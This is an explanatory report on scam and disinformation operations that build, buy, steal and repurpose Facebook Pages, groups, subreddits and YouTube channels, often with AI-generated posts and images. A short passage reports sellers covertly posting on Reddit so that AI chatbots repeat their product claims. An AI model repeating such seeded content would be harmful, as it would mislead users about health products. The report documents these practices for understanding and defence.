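Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes what looks like a warehouse of accounts created in bulk. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. An operator had used scripts to create them in bursts and then left them almost entirely unused, apparently so that they would look older and more legitimate when needed. Software seems to have generated their Hindi names without regard to how the language works. Some were unpronounceable, and Meta compares one to calling a person "SSSSS KKKKK". Dormant accounts do not produce the behaviour that Meta's systems normally look for, so the names and unusual signals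 at registration helped Meta identify them.

Meta thinks one group was probably making the 575,000 accounts for others to use in scams, but it could not rule out that the same people planned to run the scams too. It does not report any sale. The total is also equal to only about 0.05% of the roughly 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts that Meta told a UK parliamentary committee it had taken action against in the last quarter of 2025.

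Creating such accounts is cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what vendors charge to get a new account past platforms' text-message checks. These vendors run thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes that arrive on them. The global average price was $0.08 for Meta and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At $0.08 each, codes for 575,000 accounts would cost about $46,000. This is only a rough indication, because Meta does not explain how the Pakistani accounts passed the check, and many codes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. They attribute much of the difference to whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms can block more easily.

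Empty accounts come with no audience, but an operator can use them to reach other people's audiences, for example by joining groups. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* describes a separate trade in Facebook advertising accounts, including "immortal" ones that can supposedly keep adding new advertisers after Facebook has restricted them. The organisation could not confirm that the immortal accounts work.

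### What the platforms forbid

Meta's *Spam* policy is the most explicit. It bans buying, selling or exchanging accounts, groups and Pages, as well as administrator roles and permission to post in a particular space. Unsuccessful attempts also break the rule. An administrator may still hand a Page or group to someone who takes it on out of interest, as long as nothing of value changes hands. Inside Facebook, a sale looks the same as a permitted handover, and the payment usually happens elsewhere.

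The rule was vaguer in 2018. Facebook told BBC News that selling administrator roles counted as spam, but its published standards did not specifically mention such sales, as Morter had noticed when he tried to check. Mantzarlis reports that TikTok's terms forbid buying and selling accounts, and The Website Flip, whose business includes such purchases, acknowledges that Instagram's terms do too.

YouTube's position on channel sales is less clear. Tubefilter's *As YouTube ages, its defunct channels are becoming hot commodities* (2025) reports that selling a channel breaks YouTube's terms of service and that YouTube confirmed this to the magazine Fast Company. However, the spokesperson's quoted statement is about terminating channels created to scam, mislead, spam or defraud others, and does not mention sales. Motion Invest, a broker with an interest in the matter, argues that the terms do not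 directly address the sale of a channel, but concedes that they prohibit the unauthorised sale of any part of the service. Cuevas and colleagues say only that unofficial sales probably violate YouTube's guidelines.

A buyer's risk of losing an account depends on the platform. Beluri and colleagues checked the 11,457 accounts they could identify from listings and found that 19.7% were no longer active. The share was 48% on TikTok, 46% on Instagram and 19% on X, but only 6% on Facebook and 5% on YouTube. These figures overstate enforcement against sales, because they include accounts that owners had deleted or renamed, and the platforms may have removed others for scams or spam without knowing about a sale. YouTube channels were the least likely to become inactive and had the highest median asking price of any platform in the study.

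## Pages grown on harmless content and then switched

An operator who grows a Page has no seller to pay and no rightful owner who might complain. In the commercial version of this method, the operator builds a Page about animals, religion, sport or celebrities, then later, often after renaming it, uses it to post links to ad-filled websites, offers of products that don't exist, or political stories.

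*Polarisatie als verdienmodel* ("Polarisation as a business model"), a 2026 report by Justice for Prosperity, a Dutch foundation that investigates online manipulation, describes four steps. An operator presents a Page as a source of news, sport or showbiz and gathers followers with neutral posts, sometimes buying a few followers at the start to make the Page look established. The operator then switches to posts that play on emotion, most often about migrants or politicians. Almost every one ends by inviting users to read on in the comments, where a link leads to a website that earns money from adverts. Facebook users spread the posts further, because reacting to a post or sharing it may put it in front of their friends.

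Operators can use an image generator to make the pictures of log cabins and smiling children that attract the first followers. They can use a language model to write the emotive posts, translate them for other countries and fill the linked website. Justice for Prosperity reports that AI produced both the text and the pictures in the posts it examined. Buying followers and changing a Page's name do not require AI.

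The business is older than these tools. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, point back to the Macedonian teenagers who in 2016 used eye-catching stories on Facebook to draw people to websites that earned money from Google adverts.

### An early study of 125 Pages

DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Goldstein, of Georgetown University, made the first systematic attempt to describe how such Pages used AI images. They studied 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 such images without making clear that they were synthetic. In April 2024 the Pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681.

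The researchers found the Pages by searching for near-identical captions that appeared in many places, such as "Made it with my own hands". They also followed connections between Pages, tips from Facebook users who look for AI images, and recommendations in their own feeds. They judged the images by eye. Some had obvious errors, such as a figure with three hands, and many Pages posted dozens of similar pictures in a row before moving on to another theme. This method misses operators who picked convincing images or mixed them with real photographs. The captions were also overwhelmingly in English. The 125 Pages are therefore conspicuous cases and can't show how common the practice was.

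DiResta and Goldstein sorted the Pages into three classes:

- **Spam** Pages posted low-effort material at a high rate and either used clickbait to send people to an outside website or had signs of fake follower growth.
- **Scam** Pages deceived followers by stealing, buying or exchanging control of a Page, gave a false name or address, or sold fake products.
- **Other creators** posted many AI images without disclosing it, but the researchers had no clear evidence of manipulation.

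Under these definitions, a stolen Page counts as a scam even if it posts only pictures of cabins. The study gives examples of each class but not the number of Pages in it.

One group of spam Pages posted pictures of cabins and tiny homes, and linked to a website that supposedly explained how to build them. Other spam Pages used pictures of babies, animals or celebrities and linked to ad-filled sites, some of which seemed to be mostly AI-written text. Scam Pages often implied that they sold the object in the picture. Accounts that looked fake then discussed buying it with people in the comments, or asked them for personal information.

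Many of the Pages belonged to clusters. Six Pages, with more than 400,000 followers between them, declared that they belonged to the "Pil&Pet Corporation" and had operators in Armenia, Georgia and the United States.

An AI-generated image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, drew 209,000 reactions. Posts with the caption "This is my first cake. I will be glad for your marks" collected over a million interactions in about four months. An AI-generated picture of a kitchen had 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023, which put it among the most viewed posts on Facebook. The Page that posted it had started with cooking and moved to pictures of kitchens, a change its followers could easily have missed. Most comments on the images were not about AI, and some people congratulated children on their paintings when both the children and the paintings were AI-generated.

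Several of the Pages were older than the image generators. On some of these, the operators had mostly posted links to their own websites. They then began to post more often, switched to striking AI pictures, and moved the link to the first comment. DiResta and Goldstein suggest that the operators may have expected Facebook's ranking system to favour pictures over links.

Much of the audience may not have followed the Pages. Meta reports that posts from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8% of views in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that recommendations drove much of the engagement, but they could not measure this because Meta's figures cover all content and outsiders can see view counts only for the few posts on its list of the most viewed. Their own feeds began to fill with AI images from Pages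 they didn't follow, probably because they had clicked on similar ones for the study. However, two colleagues had seen such images before they started to investigate.

If recommendations matter this much, a new Page with the right picture could reach millions of strangers.

### Renamed and stolen Pages

Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, often from names about a completely different subject. Some then gained huge numbers of followers before posting anything that could explain the growth. DiResta and Goldstein treat these jumps as suspicious.

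The Page "Life Nature" began in December 2011 as "Rock the Nation USA", where a touring band posted its concert dates. It had about 9,400 followers through the second half of 2023. On 29 December the name changed and AI images started to appear. The Page gained 328,900 followers from 31 December to 6 January, and the second post after the change received more than 32,000 likes. A booking agent for the band told the news site 404 Media that hackers had taken the Page, although the agent was its only administrator and the agent's personal profile was still intact.

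A week later, the band's fans made up only about one in 36 of "Life Nature" followers. The speed of the growth suggests the new followers were fake. If they were, the hijackers gained little from the old audience and more from the Page's 12-year history. Some real people evidently saw the posts, but the like count is not a reliable measure of how many, because likes can also be bought.

Other Pages in the study had belonged to a church in Georgia, a windmill seller and an equine services business. Thieves had taken another from a high school band in North Carolina. "Love Baby" had been the Page of a shop in Maryland. Reviews up to June 2021 mostly praised the shop, while those from late 2023 complained that everything on the Page was fake. DiResta and Goldstein think control of the Page probably changed around May 2023, when the AI images began, but they could not tell whether it had been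 stolen or bought.

Meta told the researchers that it had acted against Page owners engaged in inauthentic behaviour and reduced the reach of the clickbait websites.

### Networks run from Vietnam

Since then, investigators have mostly found larger networks that post invented news, many of them traced to Vietnam. The American fact-checking site Lead Stories wrote about Vietnamese spam networks as early as 2021. Its *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) counts at least 300 such Pages aimed at Americans, with stories about more than 500 celebrities, and lists similar findings from Sweden, Poland, Hungary, Australia and Canada.

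Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 Pages, run largely from Vietnam, that targeted Canada, the United States, Britain and other parts of Europe. The Pages had published 355,296 posts since 2025, including 3,919 on one day in May 2026. Together, the posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each. The operators used one story template for many public figures, including politicians from opposing parties.

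The researchers checked 5,894 posts from the network's Canadian news Pages and found that 54% were false or unsupported. Typically, the writer attached an invented quotation or statistic to a real subject. The other 46% probably made the Pages harder to dismiss, since a reader who checked one story might well find it accurate. The 54% figure can't be generalized to the whole network, because the sample is less than 2% of its output and leaves out the Pages aimed at other countries.

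The median Page in the Canadian study had 11,000 followers, compared with 81,000 in the earlier study. Part of that difference is probably due to method, since DiResta and Goldstein often found Pages because their posts had already spread widely. Operators may also have switched to running hundreds of small Pages, so that they lose little when Facebook removes one.

Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues, who are Dutch, Belgian and American fact-checkers, published the largest of these investigations in November 2026. *Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN'ers onterecht dood op Facebook* ("Vietnamese fake-news factories wrongly declare 70 Dutch celebrities dead on Facebook") describes 756 Dutch-language Pages with hidden operators in Vietnam. The Pages published at least 931,000 posts in two years, mainly AI-generated and translated items about celebrities, television and politics. They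 falsely announced the deaths of at least 70 well-known Dutch people and 20 well-known Flemish people, including King Willem-Alexander and the cyclist Eddy Merckx.

The Pages had 8.7 million followers in total, but a sample suggested that a large share were fake. Their posts drew 27.3 million reactions and 8.9 million comments, or about 39 per post. The Canadian study's much higher figure includes shares and comes mainly from larger, English-speaking markets, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

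At least half of the 756 Pages, or 378, trace back to BeeUp, a company in Hanoi. Its chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, had ignored journalists for years but agreed to an interview for this investigation. He admitted that his employees published fake news and said nobody checked the posts. He said about 25 employees each made posts for three or four countries, mostly in Europe, which he described as fairly easy to exploit. BeeUp therefore ran at least 15 Dutch-language Pages per employee, in addition to its Pages in other languages. It would be very hard for so few people to write and translate that much without AI.

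In Sweden, the same company's Pages relied on sentimental stories. Phương Linh (2026), in *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'*, recounts how the investigators Källkritikbyrån examined a post with a photograph of a tearful nurse called Inês and her account of an exhausting shift with two dying patients. AI had produced both the picture and the story, and the post drew more than 65,000 interactions. It came from a Page called Sverige Direkt, which had appeared in mid-July 2025 and also posted about firefighters, refuse workers and military families. The Page listed an American phone number and an email address with a Vietnamese domain. The investigators searched for that domain and found several more Pages with names like "Svenska Nyheter Idag" ("Swedish News Today"), which had appeared at almost the same time. In the headline, Phương Linh attributes 1,700 Pages and 10 million followers to the company.

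### From sport and showbiz to politics

A clear recent case comes from Australia. AFP's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) describes Pages with names like "Swimming Secrets" and "Tennis Triumph", which started in mid-2025 as imitation fan accounts. Several gathered tens of thousands of followers and then switched entirely to national politics. One widespread story falsely claimed that Pauline Hanson, who leads the far-right One Nation party, had launched a $12 million lawsuit against the prime minister's Labor Party. The Pages gave contact details belonging to American hotels and casinos, while Facebook listed several of their administrators as being in Vietnam.

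The sports stage was not entirely harmless. The Pages mixed genuine athlete updates with a claim that the swimmer Mollie O'Callaghan would give up the next Olympics if a transgender athlete could compete. The story would interest swimming fans, and it also tested how they responded to a political argument. AFP had earlier found more than 30 baseball Pages, mostly run from Vietnam, that spread false political claims before the World Series.

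One Nation called the Australian Pages foreign interference. The Pages linked to advert-filled websites of AI-generated articles, which suggests a commercial motive, although AFP could not independently confirm who was behind them. State-backed operators also rename dormant Pages, so a change of subject alone is not enough to establish the motive. Meta removed 13 of the Pages in March 2026, after AFP had asked it for comment. By then "AU News Today", a Page started in mid-February, was already publishing similar political stories, without having posted about sport first.

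Other operators make the change slowly. Justice for Prosperity traced 21 Pages, with more than 620,000 followers in total, to a young couple working from home in Groningen, in the Netherlands. It collected the full history of one Page, 10,171 posts from October 2023 to February 2026. In the first month the Page published humour and lifestyle posts and nothing political. In October 2025, when the Netherlands held a general election, more than half of its posts were political or polarising. The couple's political posts drew on average 3.4 times as much interaction as their posts on other subjects, and posts about Islam and religion drew 4.3 times as much. They had also published more than 2,300 of the posts at least twice, word for word.

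The couple denied any intention to encourage polarisation or spread disinformation, and described the Pages as ordinary online media that use automation. Justice for Prosperity thinks the shift was deliberate. But because of the election, a Page that simply followed what people were talking about would also have become more political that month. The detailed history also covers only one of the 21 Pages.

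Most of the Pages in the wider Dutch sample had not switched completely. Justice for Prosperity examined all 15,526 posts that 251 Pages published in one week and found that 170 of the Pages mixed showbiz with asylum, politics and crime. Showbiz posts were the most common but averaged fewer than eight comments, while posts on asylum and politics averaged more than 40. The foundation concludes that celebrity news attracts the followers and angry posts make the money. However, it measured comments and reactions, not visits to the advertising websites, and people who comment angrily on a headline may never open the link.

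Political posts appear to be a small part of the largest network's output. According to de Kanttekening's *Vietnamese bedrijven overspoelen Facebook met radicaal-rechts nepnieuws over Nederland* (2026), the November investigation found more than 40,000 misleading or invented posts about Dutch politics since late 2025. That is about 4% of the network's 931,000 posts, but the total covers two years, so the share in recent months must be higher. The political posts tended to flatter right-wing politicians such as Geert Wilders and attack migrants and left-wing politicians. The investigators attribute this slant to advertising income rather than conviction, which is consistent with Justice for Prosperity's finding that right-leaning posts drew more reactions.

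### How the operators got their Pages

Investigators know much more about what these Pages publish than about where they came from. Some operators in the 2024 study had certainly stolen their Pages, since the previous owners could confirm it. In the newer networks, operators seem mostly to have created the Pages themselves. Lavigne and colleagues found that the Canadian network's Pages were created in coordinated batches and also renamed in batches. The Swedish Pages also appeared close together in time. BeeUp's use of fake followers makes sense for a Page that starts with no audience.

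A Page's creation date can be misleading, because many of the Dutch Pages had existed for years under other names. One called "Nieuws & Verhalen" ("News & Stories") had previously been "Xtylo jam shahrukh 6691". Any followers it had under that name are unlikely to have been Dutch, so the operator probably wanted an older Page rather than its audience. Justice for Prosperity used these name histories to work out when each Page began targeting Dutch readers. The networks grew by 50 Dutch Pages in 2024 and by 142 in 2025.

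It is unclear whether the operators kept the older Pages from earlier projects, bought them or stole them. Buying them would have been affordable, given the low asking prices for Facebook accounts. Facebook publishes the locations of Page administrators, which helped investigators connect the networks to Vietnam. However, its log of a Page's old names doesn't show who ran the Page before or whether that person sold it.

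## How groups are taken over or flooded from inside

Members write most of the posts in a Facebook group, whereas the operator wrote every post on the Vietnamese networks' Pages. Group administrators can check each post before it appears. People join largely to hear from one another, and a traveller who asks about a ferry route will probably trust an answer from someone who seems to have taken it. An operator who runs the group can exploit that trust and remove anyone who objects.

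Forums on Reddit (subreddits) work in a similar way. Users create them, and volunteer moderators write and enforce rules on top of the site's own, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). Researchers know much less about how operators capture groups and subreddits than about how they capture Pages and channels. Cuevas and colleagues followed thousands of YouTube channels by their IDs, and fact-checkers have counted hundreds of Pages. Most of the evidence on captured groups comes from news reports of single cases, and some of these reports rely entirely on the account of the person who lost control.

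### What an administrator can do

"Paradise: Places and Faces" was a public Facebook group with almost 180,000 members. In spring 2025, Indicator found that the group's ten administrators were using false identities to advertise villas in Tuscany and Umbria, supposedly up for auction at €50,000 to €90,000. An estate agent was selling one of the houses for €2.9 million. The group sent people to a website with a €300 registration fee. Joost Laan, who advises foreigners on buying Italian property, said the scammers then typically told victims they had won the auction and had to quickly transfer 5% of the price.

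The administrators edited or deleted posts, blocked new comments and asked interested members to message them privately. A scammer who had joined as an ordinary member could not have stopped someone from replying with a link to the real listing.

Until shortly before, the group had the name of an immigration consultancy, apparently copied from a real company in Canada. One administrator was a Page called "Danielle Accardi", previously "Mark Bitcoin", and six of that Page's managers were in Nigeria. Indicator did not establish whether the scammers had built, bought or stolen the group. The villa photographs were stolen rather than generated, but the supposed auctioneer's portrait may have been AI-generated. Meta removed the group after Indicator shared its findings.

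An operator can keep a group even after losing most of its administrators. In 2019, The BL, a pro-Trump media outlet, ran Facebook groups through fake American profiles, many apparently created in Vietnam. The newer profiles used AI-generated faces. Snopes' *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019) describes a group whose fake administrators all disappeared, leaving one administrator, a columnist who worked for the outlet. The next day the group had seven new administrators. In November 2019, Snopes had identified 315 fake profiles and 103 groups linked to The BL. By mid-December, 282 of those profiles had disappeared, but apparently only one of the groups had.

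### Bought, claimed and stolen groups

A buyer can pay an administrator to hand over the role, as The Website Flip did when it bought a group for $2,500. On Reddit, a newcomer may not need to pay or find the owner, because users can ask the company for control of a subreddit whose moderators are inactive.

In March 2026, Reddit granted a user's request to take over r/TechPhilippines, which had more than 10,000 members. Its founder, who runs the technology site TechPinas, learned of the transfer from a Reddit message. According to TechPinas' *Cagayan de Oro Based redditor u/DtctvFngrlng Steals Moderator Status from TechPhilippines* (2026), the new moderator removed the TechPinas logo within hours and restricted the subreddit to approved members the next day. The founder says he had chosen to moderate lightly and was receiving medical treatment. This account gives only his side of the dispute,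 and the new moderator's motive is unknown.

A much larger subreddit, r/SEO, changed hands in January 2024, when its only moderator had been inactive for a few weeks. Its more than 250,000 members discuss how to rank higher in search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Large SEO Reddit Community Taken Over By New Moderators* (2024) quotes Malte Landwehr, a search specialist, as saying that the new moderators were anonymous and also ran communities about silver, cryptocurrency and investment. They were reportedly deleting old posts. MSPoweruser's *One of the top 1% subs with 250K+ members on Reddit hijacked* (2024) quotes a user who said the new moderators were trying to take over other communities too. Neither report shows that they later promoted anything to the members.

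Local forums can also be attractive targets. The Mill's *How a social media manager in Dubai took over Manchester's Reddit* is about r/Manchester, which has nearly half a million members.

Reddit can also remove active moderators. In 2023, many moderators closed their subreddits to protest new charges for outside apps, and the company replaced some of them, including the team at r/malefashionadvice, according to Engadget's *Reddit takes control of popular subreddit that protested API changes*.

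Facebook hijackers usually go after an administrator's personal account. Michelle Enriquez spent about ten years building DIY Travel Philippines, a travel-advice group with 1.7 million members. In early 2026 she entered her password on a malicious website, according to The Philippine Herald's *After Hackers Strike, DIY Travel Philippines Founder Fights*. She changed the password immediately, but within about an hour she had lost her account, her Pages and her groups, including a second one with 353,900 members. The hijackers published prohibited material from her account, so Meta disabled it.

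The hijackers contacted Enriquez and offered to return the groups for money. She refused, partly because she had found evidence that they were already trying to sell the main group. A fellow administrator recovered the related Page, but Meta at first refused to restore the group, citing the rule-breaking posts. Her team eventually got it back, according to The Philippine Herald's *Hacked, Suspended, And Left On Read*, and she now runs a second group alongside it. Neither article mentions AI-generated posts. The hijackers apparently saw the group mainly as something to ransom or sell.

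Hijackers took an Australian cleaning group with 370,000 members from its only administrator, and it then sold for $3,000, according to Seniors Discount Club's *BEWARE*. That is about $8 per 1,000 members, compared with $46 per 1,000 for the group that The Website Flip bought from its owner.

Other hijackers gain no audience. In April 2025, someone removed every administrator from a group that warned residents of Boston, in England, about floods and road closures. They then archived the group, cutting off more than 36,000 members, according to Boston Vibe's *Hackers hijack Boston's emergency community group* (2025). Nobody knew how the hijackers had got in, and the report does not mention a ransom demand.

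### From a picture in a group to a gift card

An operator who posts from many accounts can reach the members of many groups without taking over any of them. In its August 2026 threat report, Meta said it had removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used groups to find victims for gift-card fraud, mostly in the United States. This network is separate from the 575,000 dormant accounts in the same report.

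The operators posted AI-generated images, celebrity bait, and emotive religious or political material, nearly all of it in large public groups. The accounts appeared to belong to people in many countries, but a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of them. Meta linked the core of the network to individuals in Nigeria.

The captions contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns, much as advertisers put tracking codes in links. If so, the operators could have seen which pictures or groups drew the most responses and posted more of whatever worked.

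When a group member commented on one of the pictures, an account in the network would tell her that she had won a prize in a giveaway. The account would direct her off Facebook, and someone there would ask for her personal details. She would then learn that she had to pay a fee in gift cards to receive the prize. Anyone who has a gift card's code can usually spend it, so the scammers would not need a bank account that looked legitimate to her. Meta says that dealing with the financial system is one stage of fraud that scammers have not managed to automate with AI.

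According to Meta, people who saw the posts may never have reported them because they often took them for generic or unwanted content, not a scam. The picture contains no request for money, and a member who scrolls past it never sees the rest of the scam. Members who paid did so after leaving Facebook and may not have connected the loss with a picture they had commented on. A group's administrators would also have seen only the picture.

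Meta does not give the number of victims, the money lost or the number of groups affected. The 500,000 figure is a poor guide to how many people saw the posts, because Meta does not report how many of the accounts were active. It also does not say whether administrators had approved the accounts. Some administrators approve almost everyone. The founder of a University of the Philippines group told Rappler that its organisers had mostly accepted requests in bulk because checking each one took too long, and that suspected fake accounts had got in.

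Meta also removed a network that posted AI-generated religious images with manipulative prompts, to find people likely to respond. The operators then appear to have moved those people to chat groups and websites that asked for "donations". Meta calls this network large but does not say how many accounts it had or where its operators were.

The donation scheme may be harder to uncover than the fake giveaway, because donors expect nothing in return, while a person who has paid to release a prize will eventually notice that it has not arrived. Meta makes this point about a different network, which impersonated charities on Instagram, and says that many people who donated to it never realised they had been defrauded.

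Scammers can also create a group and fill it with fake endorsements to win newcomers' trust. In February, Meta (2026) and the UK National Crime Agency described a suspected scam centre in Agbor, Nigeria, that targeted British residents and Americans living in Britain. According to preliminary police findings, the scammers posed as cryptocurrency traders and ran Facebook groups full of invented testimonials.

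### Moderators and AI-written posts

Companies also promote products in communities they do not control. In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said sellers had been covertly posting about these products so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts and repeat them to their users, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

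TechSpot reported that one moderator was worried about physical harm to readers. The ban also stops genuine members from starting new discussions of those subjects. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, moderators had relied on what one of them called "pattern recognition" and had to weigh enforcement against the risk of punishing real users.

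Companies can buy this kind of promotion as a service. RedRover advertises "an army of agents" that publishes blog articles and Reddit posts, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers*. A video game marketing agency boasted that users and moderators had mistaken its promotional posts for real discussion, according to PC Gamer's *Game marketing company takes down blog post*. The agency had reason to exaggerate, but moderators cannot easily disprove such a claim because they don't know which posts they have missed.

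*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) is the most detailed study of how moderators deal with AI text. It is based on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators who together ran more than 100 subreddits. The moderators complained that AI posts were often inaccurate or off-topic and left less room for human connection. They looked for signs of AI use in a post's wording and its author's behaviour, which took time and led to mistakes. Some used detection software, but none of it was reliable enough to use alone. They were also careful about accusing members of using AI.

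Lloyd and colleagues chose moderators who already restricted AI content, so the interviews don't represent moderators in general. In their survey of subreddit rules, 4% of communities had a rule about AI, compared with 20% of the largest 1%. Both the survey and the interviews date from summer 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

Software can also flag human writing by mistake. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested a freely available detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. The gap is small, and some flagged posts may have been AI-written. The detector was designed for GPT-2, a 2019 model, so newer detectors may behave differently. Still, a moderator who removed every flagged post would probably penalize some people for their writing style.

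La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (*Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025) measured the share of AI text in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment only if it was at least 250 tokens long (very roughly 190 words) and their detector was at least 99% confident. This made false alarms less likely but excluded about three-quarters of the comments they had collected. AI text was marginal overall, with monthly peaks of 8.46% in r/teenagers and 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.28%. The r/malefashionadvice peak came in July 2023, the year Reddit replaced that subreddit's moderators, but the researchers do not connect the two.

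AI-written comments received about as many net upvotes as human ones, so members' votes did not filter them out. A small fraction of users often produced most of the AI text. La Cava and colleagues did not investigate why, but some users may have been promoting something and others may have wanted help with their English. The share of AI text in groups has probably risen since 2024. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026, although it does not measure groups.

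These moderation studies all cover Reddit, where researchers can collect public posts in bulk. Facebook group administrators face similar decisions, and Facebook may penalise the whole group for what appears in it. The British consumer organisation Which? runs a 42,000-member group that warns people about scams, and its staff apply strict criteria when approving posts. From January 2025, Facebook repeatedly warned that it might disable the group for breaking its rules, according to Which?'s *Meta mayhem*. Posts that warn about a scam often reproduce it, which may be why Facebook objected.

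## What happens to an audience after a channel changes hands

Nearly all members of the west London Facebook group left when they learned that its administrator had sold it. A YouTube channel's subscribers may never learn of a sale, because they mostly hear only from the channel, and its new owner has no reason to tell them. The best evidence on what happens next comes from Cuevas and colleagues, who recorded thousands of channels before and after a change of identity.

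### How the researchers followed the channels

One of the study's two samples was 4,641 channels listed on Fameswap, which the researchers checked about every three days. A listing does not prove a sale, so when one of these channels changed identity, a buyer may have been responsible, or the existing owner may have failed to find a buyer and tried a new subject.

Channels for sale are not typical of YouTube, so the researchers took a broader sample from Social Blade, an analytics website that tracks more than 68 million YouTube channels. They picked about 1.4 million at random and recorded each one around New Year 2025 and again in late March.

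The researchers counted a channel as repurposed if a reader could see no connection between its old and new identities. They arrived at this definition after the lead author visited 104 channels every week for a month and two researchers then independently judged another 54. They decided that a change in the videos was not enough. Their figures therefore exclude a channel that keeps its name while moving from cooking to politics. They would also exclude a gradual switch like the one Justice for Prosperity described in the Netherlands, unless the name changed too.

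The researchers could not read every pair of snapshots, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o model apply the definition. They checked 1,020 of its decisions on the Social Blade channels by hand and agreed with 95.5% of them. They also used GPT-4o to label what channels posted, based on descriptions and video titles but not the videos themselves, so a "political" label does not indicate whether a video was accurate.

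### Subscriber counts and removals

Of the Fameswap channels, 1,024 changed identity during the study, or more than a fifth. Together they had over 193 million subscribers.

The researchers tracked these channels' subscriber counts from four weeks before the switch to 12 weeks after. They compared them with Fameswap channels that had kept their identity, which they followed for 16 weeks from listing. Most channels were growing slowly before the switch, and the comparison group continued to do so. The repurposed channels also gained subscribers on average, often substantially. Their average count did not jump or drop suddenly, as it might have if buyers had bought fake subscribers in bulk or YouTube had deleted many bots at once.

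A subscriber count is a net figure, however. A channel with 100,000 subscribers that loses 5,000 of them and gains 8,000 new ones appears to have grown by 3%, although one in 20 of its original subscribers has left. Cuevas and colleagues acknowledge that new subscribers may hide some departures. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the new identity from the effect of the new owner's effort. Someone who has just bought a channel has reason to upload videos, while a seller waiting for a buyer may post little. Some of the growth might have happened under the old name if the new owner had been equally active.

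YouTube does not appear to remove channels for changing identity. About 85% of the Fameswap channels were still online after 200 days, and the researchers found no significant difference between those that had changed identity and those that had not. They had expected more suspensions because unofficial sales probably violate YouTube's guidelines.

Channels on Fameswap seem to disappear faster than ordinary ones. In the Social Blade sample, 3.3% of channels disappeared between the first check and the second, two to three months later. Assuming a constant rate, about 6% of the Fameswap channels would have disappeared in that time. YouTube may have removed more of them for spam or other violations, but some owners may have deleted their own channels.

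### What the channels posted

After the switch, 545 of the 1,024 channels (53%) carried policy-sensitive content. Ideological content appeared on 374 and financial content on 286, so at least 115 had both. The seller's original category was a poor predictor of later content, and channels about food or motivation could end up with policy-sensitive content as readily as others.

The 53% figure covers a broad ideological group that includes news, religion, politics and health. The researchers added religion even though YouTube's guidelines do not single it out. Many ordinary channels also cover these subjects. The table shows how often these subjects appeared on repurposed channels and on a random sample of Social Blade channels that had kept their identity. All the channels had more than 1,000 subscribers.

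| Content | Repurposed, Fameswap | Repurposed, Social Blade | Comparison channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 21.7% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| Religion | 20.8% | 19.4% | 15.4% |
| News | 18.3% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Making money | 16.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Cryptocurrency | 11.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| AI-generated content | 11.2% | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| Health | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| Gambling | 5.6% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

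Politics was slightly more common on the repurposed Fameswap channels than on the comparison channels, and health was less common. Cryptocurrency was about eight times as common, and gambling more than three times as common. People who repurpose channels therefore seem to favour subjects that make money quickly, although political channels can make money too.

The researchers say the channels switched from harmless subjects to policy-sensitive ones. But they compared the single category the seller chose for the listing with detailed labels for what the channel posted later. A channel listed under "motivation" may already have been offering investment tips, so some of the 545 channels may have changed less than it appears.

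### How common repurposing is

In the Social Blade sample, 10,200 channels changed their handles between January and March 2025. GPT-4o classed 3,584 of them as repurposed. After correcting for its error rate, Cuevas and colleagues estimate the true number at 3,384 to 3,456, or about 0.25% of the sample in three months. At that rate, about 1% of the sample would be repurposed in a year.

If the estimate holds for all the channels on Social Blade, more than 160,000 were repurposed in those three months. Most were probably small. Only 1,074 of the repurposed channels the researchers found had more than 1,000 subscribers, although these had 44 million between them. If the same proportion holds across Social Blade, about 50,000 repurposed channels had more than 1,000 subscribers. Social Blade does not publish how it finds channels and probably favours popular ones, so the rate across all of YouTube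 could be different.

Some audiences had probably seen their channel change its name before the study began. The researchers found old copies of 819 Fameswap channels in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and 332 of them had previously used a different handle. The archived pages did not show whether these were minor edits or complete changes of identity. A buyer who pays for a loyal following may therefore get one that an earlier owner built for another purpose.

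### AI content and the odds of repurposing

The researchers found AI-generated content on 11.2% of the repurposed Fameswap channels (about 115), 6.6% of the repurposed Social Blade channels (about 69) and 2.2% of the comparison channels (about 65). AI content was more common on repurposed channels, but the researchers identified none on nearly nine in ten of those from Fameswap.

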